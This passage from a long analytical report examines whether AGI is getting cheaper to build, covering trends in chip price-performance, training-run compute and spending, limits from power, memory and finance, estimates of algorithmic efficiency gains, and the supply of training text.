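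Google, by contrast, got 5.8 times the H100's figure from its own TPU v6e chip. The comparison favors the TPU because Google pays its manufacturing partners rather than Nvidia, whose price includes a large profit margin. It also shows that a good part of the price of computation is profit. Competition could therefore make computation cheaper without any advance in engineering, though it could remove that margin only once.

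Chip prices also don't include the servers, networks and buildings that chips need. If those don't get cheaper as quickly, the price-performance of a whole data centre improves more slowly than that of its chips.

### Number formats and memory

Some past gains in chip speed came from storing each number less precisely, in fewer bits, a method that engineers have almost used up. AI developers found that models work well with less precise numbers than scientific computing needs. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles the number of operations a chip can do per second. Common formats went from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Going from 32 to 4 takes three halvings, which makes a chip about eight times as fast. Spread over ten years, that would add 23% a year to the growth in speed.

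In practice, a change of format often came with other improvements. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* reports that switching from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit arithmetic on specialised circuits made chips about ten times as fast. But a 4-bit number has only sixteen possible values, so there is little or no room to shorten numbers further. The 49% estimate doesn't count a switch to shorter numbers as an improvement, because Epoch multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in the format. Forecasters who extend older trends in raw operations per dollar may be counting on a gain that won't happen again.

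Memory also limits how much work a chip can do, because the chip can only do arithmetic on numbers that have arrived from its memory. In Epoch's data on 47 chips, speed doubled every 2.3 years, while memory capacity and the rate at which memory delivers data doubled only every four. At those rates, speed would grow about twentyfold over a decade and memory less than sixfold. Chips would spend more of their time waiting for data, and buyers would get less useful work than the specifications suggest.

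Peak operations per dollar can understate progress as well as overstate it, depending on the work. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. For running agents, new chips were improving faster than their peak speed implied.

### Why training runs grew fivefold a year

Developers can increase the compute in a training run by using more chips, faster chips or more time. For leading models since 2018, Epoch AI estimates that the number of chips grew by a factor of 1.69 a year, the length of runs by 1.53 and the speed of each chip by 1.41. These estimates don't show how much of the growth in compute came from cheaper computation and how much from higher spending, because a faster chip may also cost more.

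According to Epoch, the compute used to train the largest language models has grown fivefold a year, while the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold. This implies that the compute each dollar buys has grown by a factor of 1.43 a year, which is close to direct measurements of price-performance.

Longer runs count as higher spending, because using the same chips for twice as long costs twice as much. Epoch AI finds that the length of the largest runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Dividing the 3.5-fold yearly growth in cost by 1.4 gives 2.5, the yearly growth in the dollar value of the hardware developers use at once.

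Because these growth rates multiply, their logarithms add up, and each logarithm's share of the total is a reasonable measure of its contribution.

| Source of growth | Factor per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper computation | 1.43 | 22% |
| Longer runs | 1.4 | 21% |
| More hardware at once, in dollars | 2.5 | 57% |
| All three | 5 | 100% |

Spending, including spending on longer runs, accounts for about 78% of the growth in training compute. Over five years at these rates, a training run would use about 3,000 times as much compute and cost about 525 times as much. With a constant budget, it would use only six times as much compute.

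Spending accounts for most of the growth in training compute, though its exact share is uncertain. Even if training compute grew only fourfold a year, the bottom of Epoch's interval, and price-performance grew by 66% a year, the top of its interval, spending would still account for more than 60% of the growth. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* also finds that most of the growth for notable models since 2010 came from spending, and some from better hardware.

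Training compute has therefore grown mostly because companies are willing to pay more for it. In the inequality *B* × *P* × *A* ≥ *R*, the budget *B* has grown much faster than price-performance *P*, but only for the biggest spenders. A university with a constant budget would have needed about six years to increase its compute tenfold, whereas the largest training runs grew that much in less than a year and a half.

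### A slower pace since GPT-4?

The fivefold trend may already be out of date. Our World in Data, using Epoch's database, estimates that training GPT-6 Astra took about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the highest estimate for any model. GPT-4 took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, so the record has grown at most 94-fold in three and a half years, or 3.7-fold a year. Growth since 2025 looks even slower. An earlier Epoch AI summary lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Astra used less than twice as much fourteen months later.

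The cost of the largest runs also seems to have grown more slowly. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg puts the most expensive known run at hundreds of millions of dollars in July 2026, about ten times the cost of GPT-4. If costs had grown 3.5-fold a year, they would have risen about sixtyfold. Poleg also uses Epoch's database, so the chart isn't independent confirmation of a slowdown. About half of the notable models in the database have no compute estimate, and many of those are the newest leading models. Anthropic, for instance, could have done a larger run than OpenAI without outsiders knowing.

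If the slowdown is real, a shortage of chips probably doesn't fully explain it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using computing power equivalent to 1.7 million H100s, each of which can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. If OpenAI had put all of that capacity into one training run for nine months, at a third of the chips' peak speed, the run would have used about 2.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 28 times Astra's total. But OpenAI devoted about half of its compute in 2025 to serving customers, and in 2024 most of its research and development compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

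A training run is only part of the cost of developing a model. If AGI required a billion-dollar run, a company might need to spend several billion more on experiments to work out how to design that run.

### What companies spend on compute

AI companies' spending on compute is still growing very quickly. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. The company spent $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been roughly tripling each year. It reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

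AI companies' computing budgets cover research, training and customers' use. Epoch AI, drawing on press reports, puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion on compute for training and research and $2.7 billion on inference, out of total expenses of $9.7 billion. The $4.1 billion is several times the cost of any known training run.

The companies have promised to spend much more. In April 2026 Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years for up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). By September it had made $517 billion of such deals in 11 months, according to the headline of The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*.

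AI companies pay for some of this computing power with revenue. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's went from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. But both companies' spending plans depend on revenue they don't have yet.

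### The world's supply of AI chips

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI has some evidence that growth has slowed further, but cautions that the further slowdown isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Cheaper computation accounts for more of the growth in computing power worldwide than in frontier training. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has been rising by about 70% a year. Combined with a 49% yearly improvement in price-performance, that gives growth of 2.5 times a year, which matches Epoch's measurement. Cheaper computation would then account for about 43% of the growth. The match is partly luck, because capital spending also pays for buildings and power, but higher spending and cheaper computation do seem to contribute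 similar amounts.

Epoch AI measures total computing capacity in H100-equivalents. A chip that can do 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3. By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch's *Data Insights* reports that shipments of Google's TPU chips came to 2 million in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the quarter before.

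Individual sites have grown faster than the total. The computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The largest known site is now Colossus 2 in Memphis, with about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. This rate of growth probably won't last. The largest site Epoch expects by January 2028 is Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million, which would mean a doubling about every eleven months. Sites of this size take about two years to build, so a larger one finished by then would have to be under construction already.

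### Limits on further growth

The limit that developers may reach first is the length of training runs. A company that wants the best possible model by a certain date can start at once or wait for better chips and algorithms and then train for a shorter time. Suppose that hardware and algorithms together improve by a factor of *g* a year, and that a run keeps the methods and chips it started with. A run of *T* years that ends on a fixed date then achieves an effective compute proportional to

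*T* × *g*⁻ᵀ

This is greatest when *T* = 1 / ln(*g*). Epoch AI assumes that each year algorithms become three times as efficient and price-performance improves by a factor of 1.35, so *g* is 4.05 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. On current trends, the largest runs would reach that length around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The best length gets shorter if progress speeds up.

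When training runs stop getting longer, annual growth in training compute falls from fivefold to 3.6-fold, unless developers add chips faster to compensate. On Epoch AI's podcast in 2025, Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman discussed a larger slowdown, to between 2.5-fold and threefold a year. Edelman argued that companies want products quickly and that three to six months of training was already reasonable, since a lot of work remains after the main run. The small increase from Grok 4 to GPT-6 Astra fits the predicted slowdown.

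Manufacturing is harder to speed up because it depends on so few companies. Nearly all leading AI chips come from TSMC, mostly from its factories in Taiwan. TSMC needs machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. TSMC also packages the processors with high-bandwidth memory, a fast type of memory that comes mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. If any of these companies expands too slowly, it holds back the others. Memory was perhaps the tightest constraint in late 2025, when a Micron executive called the gap between supply and demand the most significant in his 25 years in the industry. Memory helps make AI chips faster but is also making them more expensive, and it now accounts for 63% of the cost of their components, up from 52% at the start of 2024.

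Electrical power is a growing constraint because computation per watt and computation per dollar have improved at about the same rate. The power that new chips need therefore grows roughly in proportion to spending on them. By late 2025 the world's AI data centres had a capacity of tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York State.

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, studied 500 systems and found that the leading system's power needs doubled every year while its hardware cost grew 1.9-fold. In March 2025 the leader was xAI's first Colossus, with 200,000 chips, 300 megawatts and $7 billion of hardware. If these trends continued, the leading system in 2030 would have two million chips, need nearly 10 gigawatts and use over $170 billion of hardware. The largest sites reached about a gigawatt in 2026, which is ahead of the trend. That makes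 a limit on power before 2030 look less likely now, but supplying ten gigawatts to one site is still much harder than supplying one. Developers could also split a training run among several sites.

Money may be the most serious limit in the longer run. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) estimated the biggest cloud companies' capital spending on AI at nearly $700 billion for 2026, and Epoch AI projected over $1 trillion for 2027. In June, Epoch expected the combined spending of five of these companies to exceed their cash from operations by the third quarter of 2026. They can borrow, and lenders have been willing. An Epoch case study found nearly $50 billion of debt financing Anthropic's data centres, much of it arranged before the company's revenue rose sharply, and concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

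Even with willing lenders, OpenAI and Anthropic can't outgrow the chip industry indefinitely. So far, they have grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its output. At the end of 2025, they had an estimated 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute. If their share is 20% and their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, they would have 40% in two and a half years and about 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the total.

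To keep computing power growing fourfold a year, the industry would then have to more than double its capital spending annually, even with better chips. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, doubling every year would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8% of what the world economy produces in a year today. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

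Training compute could still grow a great deal by the end of the decade. Sevilla and Edelman expected a run of about 10²⁹ FLOP by then, roughly a hundred times GPT-6 Astra's. To reach that size, compute would have to grow about threefold a year from Astra, which is slower than the average since GPT-4 but faster than the growth since Grok 4. If growth fell to 2.5-fold a year, the largest run at the end of 2030 would be about half that size. Epoch AI still considers the current trends likely to continue until 2030, while the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats a slowdown, a steady pace and an acceleration as all plausible. After 2030, how much compute grows depends mostly on whether AI earns enough to pay for its own expansion.

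### If spending stops growing

If spending on AI chips stayed flat, the world's stock of AI compute would still grow, because companies would keep buying better chips each year and most of the old ones would still work. Suppose the stock has just tripled in a year, so that two-thirds of it is new. If buyers spend the same amount each year and price-performance improves by 49% a year, the stock will roughly double the next year and grow by about 75% the year after. Growth will then keep slowing until it settles near 49% a year.

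Companies could also keep increasing the size of the largest training runs for a while by moving compute from other uses. After that, training runs would grow only as fast as price-performance improved, and the rest of the growth in effective compute would have to come from more efficient algorithms. The table shows how long a thousandfold increase in effective compute would take, using Epoch's estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, with an interval of two to six.

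| Assumption | Compute per run | Effective compute | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend since 2020 continues | 5× a year | 15× a year | 2.6 years |
| Runs stop getting longer | 3.6× | 10.7× | 2.9 years |
| Spending also stops growing | 1.49× | 4.5× | 4.6 years |
| Same, with algorithms improving only twofold | 1.49× | 3× | 6.3 years |
| Same, with no better algorithms | 1.49× | 1.49× | 17 years |

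If AGI needed a thousand times the effective compute of today's largest training run, it would be delayed by about two years if spending stopped growing, and by more than a decade if algorithms also stopped improving. With spending flat, better algorithms would account for about 73% of the growth in effective compute, assuming researchers could keep finding them without ever-larger experiment budgets.

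## How better algorithms reduce the computing power needed

Forecasters commonly assume that algorithms become about three times as efficient every year. That number is much less certain than the growth in computing power. Analysts can count chips, but to measure efficiency they have to work out how much compute an older method would have needed to match a newer one, and usually nobody has run the experiment.

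The efficiency gain between two methods is a ratio at equal performance:

gain = compute the old method needs ÷ compute the new method needs

AlexNet was a 2012 network that recognised objects in photographs. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that developers in 2019 could match its accuracy with 1/44 of the compute used to train it (cited in Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025). On average, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year. At constant chip prices, a training run that cost $44,000 in 2012 would have cost $1,000 in 2019.

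The ratio has no value if the old method can't reach the required performance with any amount of compute.

"Algorithms" here covers the design of the network, the procedure that adjusts its parameters, and the choice of how large to make it. Most estimates of algorithmic progress also include the effect of better training data, because researchers usually compare finished models that differ in both algorithms and data.

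### The threefold estimate

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which Anson Ho of Epoch AI and eight co-authors published in 2024. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's performance from its size and the amount of text it learned from. They also let performance depend on the year. A simplified version is

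performance = *β* × ln(compute) + *γ* × year

Better methods raise performance by *γ* each year. A developer who kept the old methods could get the same improvement by raising ln(compute) by *γ*/*β*, so *γ*/*β* is the yearly growth rate of efficiency.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports an estimate that the compute language models need for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.7-fold a year, with an interval of about 1.8 to 6.3. A separate estimate for image recognition is that the compute needed halved every nine months. But when Epoch AI recalculated the language estimate with updated data, the interval widened to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year, as Ho notes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

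The method has trouble separating the effect of better algorithms from the effects of everything else that changed over the same years, especially compute. It also assumes that all developers had equally good algorithms at any given time. If the developers with the most data also had the best algorithms, the equation would attribute to data some of the gains that came from algorithms, and so understate algorithmic progress.

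The estimates may instead overstate progress. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, compared the fitted effect of more data with results from controlled experiments, where the algorithm stays the same, and found that the fitted effect looked too small. This effect corresponds to *β*, and the growth rate is *γ* divided by *β*, so too small a value would make progress look too fast, by a factor of about nine on a first pass. If the same correction applied to compute, a gain of 2.7-fold a year would shrink to about 12% a year. Ho has called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

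### Retraining old and new methods

Researchers can avoid this problem by using both the old and the new method to train their own models, at several sizes and on the same data. They measure each model's loss, which is how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Then they calculate the ratio of the compute the two methods need to reach the same loss.

Gundlach and colleagues did this with a very small transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models. They changed one component at a time:

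| Change | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers inside the network at an earlier step | 1.87× |
| A better procedure for adjusting the parameters | 1.67× |
| A new way of representing word order | 1.44× |
| A different function inside each layer | 1.17× |
| Changing how the size of the adjustments falls during training | under 1.05× |

The gains were also smaller in combination. Four of the newer components would have given a 3.55-fold gain over their predecessors if their separate gains had multiplied, but together they gave only 1.33-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare testing components separately to fitting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than a Model T ever did because its other parts don't suit the engine, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

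Together, the changes tested in the experiments, including the move to transformers, made training 7.9 times as efficient at this scale. Adding other researchers' estimates for improvements the experiments couldn't cover brought the total gain to 76 times. The 2024 estimate implied a gain of 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023, about 290 times as large as that total.

### Gains that grow with scale

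Most of that gap disappears if some improvements are worth more in larger training runs. To check, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one piece at a time while updating an internal memory, and was the leading design for language before transformers arrived in 2017. For a training run of *C* FLOP, they found

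transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × *C*^(−0.093)

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × *C*^(−0.067)

The 1.9 is loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The transformer's exponent is larger, so its loss falls faster as compute grows. By these equations, a transformer needs about 3.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to get within 2.5 of the minimum, and an LSTM needs about 8.4 × 10¹⁷, or 25 times as much (29 times with the unrounded equations). For an easier target, within 3.4 of the minimum, the LSTM needs only 7.9 times as much. Whenever a transformer's compute grows tenfold, an LSTM's has to grow about 24-fold to match its loss.

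The second large gain came from correcting a mistake in how developers divided compute between model size and training text. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens of text, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a bigger model and more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most additional compute into size. A developer who followed their rule with ten times the compute would make the model 5.4 times as big but use only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 the DeepMind researchers who trained Chinchilla found that size and text should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each for the same tenfold increase in compute.

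Kaplan's group went wrong partly because its experiments were small, and the mistake wastes little computing power at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the gain from correcting it, which comes to about 1.2-fold for a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and 7-fold at 10²³. These figures assume that developers followed the old rule, which is unclear for many models.

At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, moving from LSTMs to transformers under the pre-Chinchilla scaling rule improves algorithmic efficiency 352-fold. The Chinchilla correction multiplies that gain by 3.7, and all other algorithmic improvements multiply it by another 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, transformers and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of it.

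Most of the apparent progress may therefore have come from two ideas that became more valuable as compute budgets grew, rather than from a steady supply of new ideas. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which developers switched to transformers in 2018 and then changed nothing except the amount of compute. The method behind the threefold estimate would still register new algorithmic progress every year, because the transformer's lead over the LSTM would keep widening.

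The choice of baseline can therefore determine how fast algorithms appear to improve. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger models with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the model's parameters for each token. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary transformers, because they are always twice as efficient as those.

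This explanation of the threefold estimate extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude of compute from experiments whose largest transformers had 29 million parameters. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold. When they made the same change another way, it ranged from 17-fold to more than two million-fold. They may also have tuned the LSTMs less well than researchers have learned to tune transformers. The two innovations still accounted for most of the progress in every variation, so their importance is better established than the size of the total gain.

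Other improvements may also depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain keeps growing with compute. Their estimates differ widely, with one putting the gain at 7-fold for 10²² FLOP and the other at 20-fold for only 10²⁰.

### Comparing models by capability

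Predicting text is only a means to an end, and many recent improvements barely affect it. Ho also led a team that measured efficiency by what models can do. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used an early version of the scale behind the ECI and assumed that

*capability* = *k* × ln(*F*) + *b*

where *F* is training compute, *k* is how much capability extra compute adds, and *b* is the quality of a model's algorithms and data. The calculation takes four steps:

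1. Choose a family of models that one developer trained in different sizes with the same methods, and plot capability against ln(*F*). The slope is *k*. For three families of Meta's LLaMA models, it averaged 0.168.
2. Use this *k* to work out *b* for all the other models.
3. Measure how quickly *b* rises among the most capable models of each date. It rose by 0.297 a year.
4. Convert the rise into compute. A developer with unchanged methods would need *e*^(0.297/0.168), or about six, times as much compute to make the same progress.

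So the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year. The answer depends heavily on which family supplies *k*:

| Model family | *k* | Efficiency gain per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× | 2× to 10× |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1× to 10× |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7× to 50× |

A low *k* means that extra compute adds little capability, so better methods have to explain more of the improvement. Each family contains only four models, and Ho and colleagues don't know why LLaMA 3.1 differs so much from the others. The estimated gain fell to 2.7-fold a year when they calculated *k* from all models with known compute, and rose to 20-fold when they fitted compute and time together. They also assumed that a better method helps equally at every scale, because they didn't have enough data to test this.

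### Catch-up progress

Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to match a level of capability that a model has already reached. To measure it, analysts choose a level, list the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fit a line to the logarithm of their compute over time. Ho and colleagues did this for ten overlapping ranges of capability and found that the compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, depending on the range, with a median of about 10.

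Aaron Scher used a similar method in 2025 and got a higher result. Scher analyzed models from 2023 to 2025 and measured capability with an index that averages ten benchmarks. The median reduction in compute needed across capability levels was 16-fold a year. Giving more weight to the levels with better data produced an average of almost 60-fold, which would halve the compute needed every two months. Scher's overall guess was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold, according to Epoch AI.

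The lines often pass through only a handful of models, so one unusual model can change the slope a lot. At one capability level, Scher's method gave a rate of 30,000-fold a year. The first model to reach that level, xAI's Grok 3, took a great deal of compute, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with much less. Grok 3 was probably inefficient for its time, since Anthropic can't have developed and applied a better algorithm in that week. Outliers don't explain the whole result, though. When Scher left out Grok 3 and another suspect model, the average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold.

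More generally, the method always selects the models with the lowest compute estimates. Outsiders have to guess the compute behind many models, and whenever they guess too low, the error looks like a gain in efficiency. Later models may also have had more training for the benchmarks in the index, and many of them use more compute to answer each question. These problems all push the estimate up, so a rate of 60-fold is probably too high, though threefold looks too low for catching up.

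Catching up is also easier than being first. A follower knows that the goal is achievable, can copy published methods, and can distil an existing model by training a smaller one on its outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT with 3% of the training compute. This apparent thirtyfold gain in efficiency excludes the compute used to train BERT. The first company to build AGI would have no AGI to distil, so catch-up rates are mostly evidence of how soon others could follow.

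### Data, benchmarks and reasoning

Better data may account for more of the measured progress than better algorithms do. Millidge (2025) argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, partly because developers have replaced raw web pages with carefully selected and often AI-written text. He also thought new network designs and training methods were starting to contribute more than they had between 2022 and 2024.

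Patel and Han (2026) tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text from each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text made training 12 times as efficient, and replacing the recipe made it 3.7 times as efficient. Changing both improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold, so here too the gains from text and recipe overlap.

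Frontier models may benefit less from cleaner text than small models do. Patel and Han point out that a small model can't absorb much, so the quality of its training text matters more, whereas a large model loses less by learning from worse text. Forethought cites a study that found filtering helps small training runs but hurts sufficiently large ones. If so, filtering becomes less useful with scale, unlike transformers, whose advantage grows.

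Some of the apparent progress could come from developers tuning their models to benchmarks. Ho and colleagues tested for this by comparing scores on benchmarks that AI companies publicise with scores on ones they don't. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the publicised benchmarks, equivalent to less than three months of progress at the frontier. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so tuning probably doesn't explain much of the sixfold estimate.

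Analysts can also count the same improvement twice. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was growing about fourfold a year, and he included ways of running models better on the hardware. Byrnes suspects some of this growth should be counted as compute instead. Suppose a company buys more chips but has trouble connecting them, so the usable share of their speed falls from 60% to 40%. If its engineers get the share back to 60%, the company could call this a 1.5-fold gain. But anyone who had already counted the new chips at 60% would be counting that gain twice. Byrnes thinks improvements to the learning algorithm itself, apart from the transformer, have probably contributed less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year.

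Estimates that cover only the initial training on text miss the gains from what developers do afterwards. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from these later techniques, including letting a model use more compute when it answers. Epoch AI estimates that the first reasoning models gained as much on some science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have from a tenfold increase in training compute. However, these models use more compute to answer, so some of the compute has only moved from training to inference. Developers also publish little about how much compute the later training uses, and analysts who leave any of it out will overestimate the gains in efficiency.

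The estimates therefore measure somewhat different things:

| What the estimate compares | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7× |
| Prediction of text, 2012–2023, from published models | 2.7× |
| Prediction of text, 2012–2023, extrapolated from small experiments | 2.1× |
| Public recipes and data retrained at small scale, 2019–2025 | 1.6× |
| Benchmark performance of frontier models | 6× |
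| Cheapest model to match an earlier one, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× |

The highest estimates come from recent models and from methods that count data, distillation and reasoning, while the lowest come from small experiments that leave most of these out. Ho's best guess for all kinds of training is 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold, though he warns that his guess might change from one day to the next. One reason to believe in several-fold gains is that capabilities kept improving over the past year even though training compute grew little. Improvements in data and in later stages of training can explain this better than bigger training runs or scale-dependent algorithms can.

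Premise 2, that algorithms need less computation over time, is therefore true for the abilities that researchers can measure. Even the slowest estimate in the table, 1.6-fold a year, would reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 100 over a decade. Threefold a year would reduce it by a factor of 59,000, which would greatly change estimates of when AGI will arrive.

### Who gains from better algorithms

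If the largest gains appear only in large training runs, the richest developers benefit most from better algorithms, even when those algorithms are public. According to the equations for transformers and LSTMs, a developer with 1,000 times as much compute as a rival has nearly 15,000 times as much effective compute, where effective compute is the amount an LSTM would have needed for the same performance. For small training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved only about 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold improvement they would expect from hardware.

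In the inequality *B* × *P* × *A* ≥ *R*, algorithmic efficiency *A* then depends on the amount of compute, *B* × *P*. If AGI requires a huge training run, the relevant value of *A* is the one at that scale, so AGI could be cheaper to build than small experiments suggest. But only developers who can afford a run of that size would benefit, so the cost of building AGI could fall quickly and still be more than a university could afford.

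Better algorithms still help smaller groups. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does substantially better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A group with enough compute to train GPT-3 can therefore build a much better model today if it has the methods and data, some of which remain private. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that improvements available to all developers made training 7.5 times as efficient over the period it covers, while differences between developers' own technology changed the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of up to 61.

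Small groups may also struggle to discover scale-dependent improvements. A method that would save a large company 90% of its compute might save almost nothing, or even do harm, in an experiment a university can afford. The university would then have little reason to pursue it.

Because efficiency gains depend on scale, they would also slow if training runs stopped growing. Forethought used an earlier version of the results from Gundlach and colleagues to compare two cases. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency doubled about every 7 months for a developer whose compute kept pace with notable models, but only every 13 months, or 1.9-fold a year, for one who stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. If spending stopped growing and chips improved by 49% a year, a thousandfold increase in effective compute would take about 6.6 years at the slower rate, compared with 4.6 years if efficiency tripled every year. It may take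 even longer, because the developer at 10¹⁸ FLOP got almost all of the gain from switching to transformers, which can only happen once.

Whether efficiency gains depend on scale also affects how well a legal limit on training compute would work. One proposed international agreement would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year regardless of scale, then after four years a run at the cap would match one that originally needed 81 times as much compute. The proposal would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms. Forethought argues that if most gains depend on growing compute, the cap would stay effective for longer and restricting research would be less necessary.

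## Whether training data is becoming easier to obtain

Premise 3, that suitable training data gets easier to obtain, is less settled than the premises about chips and algorithms. Developers' need for public text is growing far faster than people are writing it. Developers can also buy private data, train on text that models have written, or build tasks that a computer grades automatically. Automatically graded tasks have worked well for mathematics and programming, but it is much less clear whether they will work for other skills AGI would need, such as running a long project.

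### How much text a training run needs

A larger model needs more text, because extra parameters are of little use without enough examples to set them. Under the Chinchilla rule that size and text should grow together, developers use about 20 tokens for each parameter. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so a run of *C* FLOP makes the best use of its compute with this many tokens:

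*D* = √(20 × *C* / 6)

For GPT-6 Astra's estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the number under the root is 3.1 × 10²⁷, so *D* is 5.6 × 10¹³. The run therefore needs 56 trillion tokens, or about 45 trillion English words, and a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. OpenAI may have chosen a different balance of model size and text. Developers often "overtrain", using a smaller model and more text, because small models are cheaper to run. With five times as many tokens per parameter, the same amount of compute would require 125 trillion tokens.

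The run of 10²⁹ FLOP that Sevilla and Edelman expected by the end of the decade would need about 580 trillion tokens.

### When public text runs out

The best-known forecast of a text shortage is *Will we run out of data?* by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022, revised 2024). They estimated that the web pages search engines index contain 510 trillion tokens, with an interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Most of this text is repetitive or badly written, and they assumed that developers could use between 10% and 40% of it. They then multiplied the usable amount by three to five, because a model can learn from the same text more than once. If a fifth of the text is usable and repetition makes it count as four times as much, the 510 trillion tokens yield about 100 trillion usable tokens and an effective stock of about 400 trillion. This is close to their central estimate, though they give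 300 trillion in a summary of the same work.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, estimate that web text grows 3% a year, while the compute spent on initial training grows fourfold. By the formula above, that growth in compute doubles the amount of text needed every year.

Villalobos and colleagues forecast that a single training run would use the whole effective stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028, when the largest runs would reach about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Fivefold overtraining would move the date a year earlier. They didn't expect AI progress to stop then, because they thought developers would probably find other data first.

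Elon Musk claimed that AI developers had exhausted all human data, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the world had reached "peak data". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* disputes both claims.

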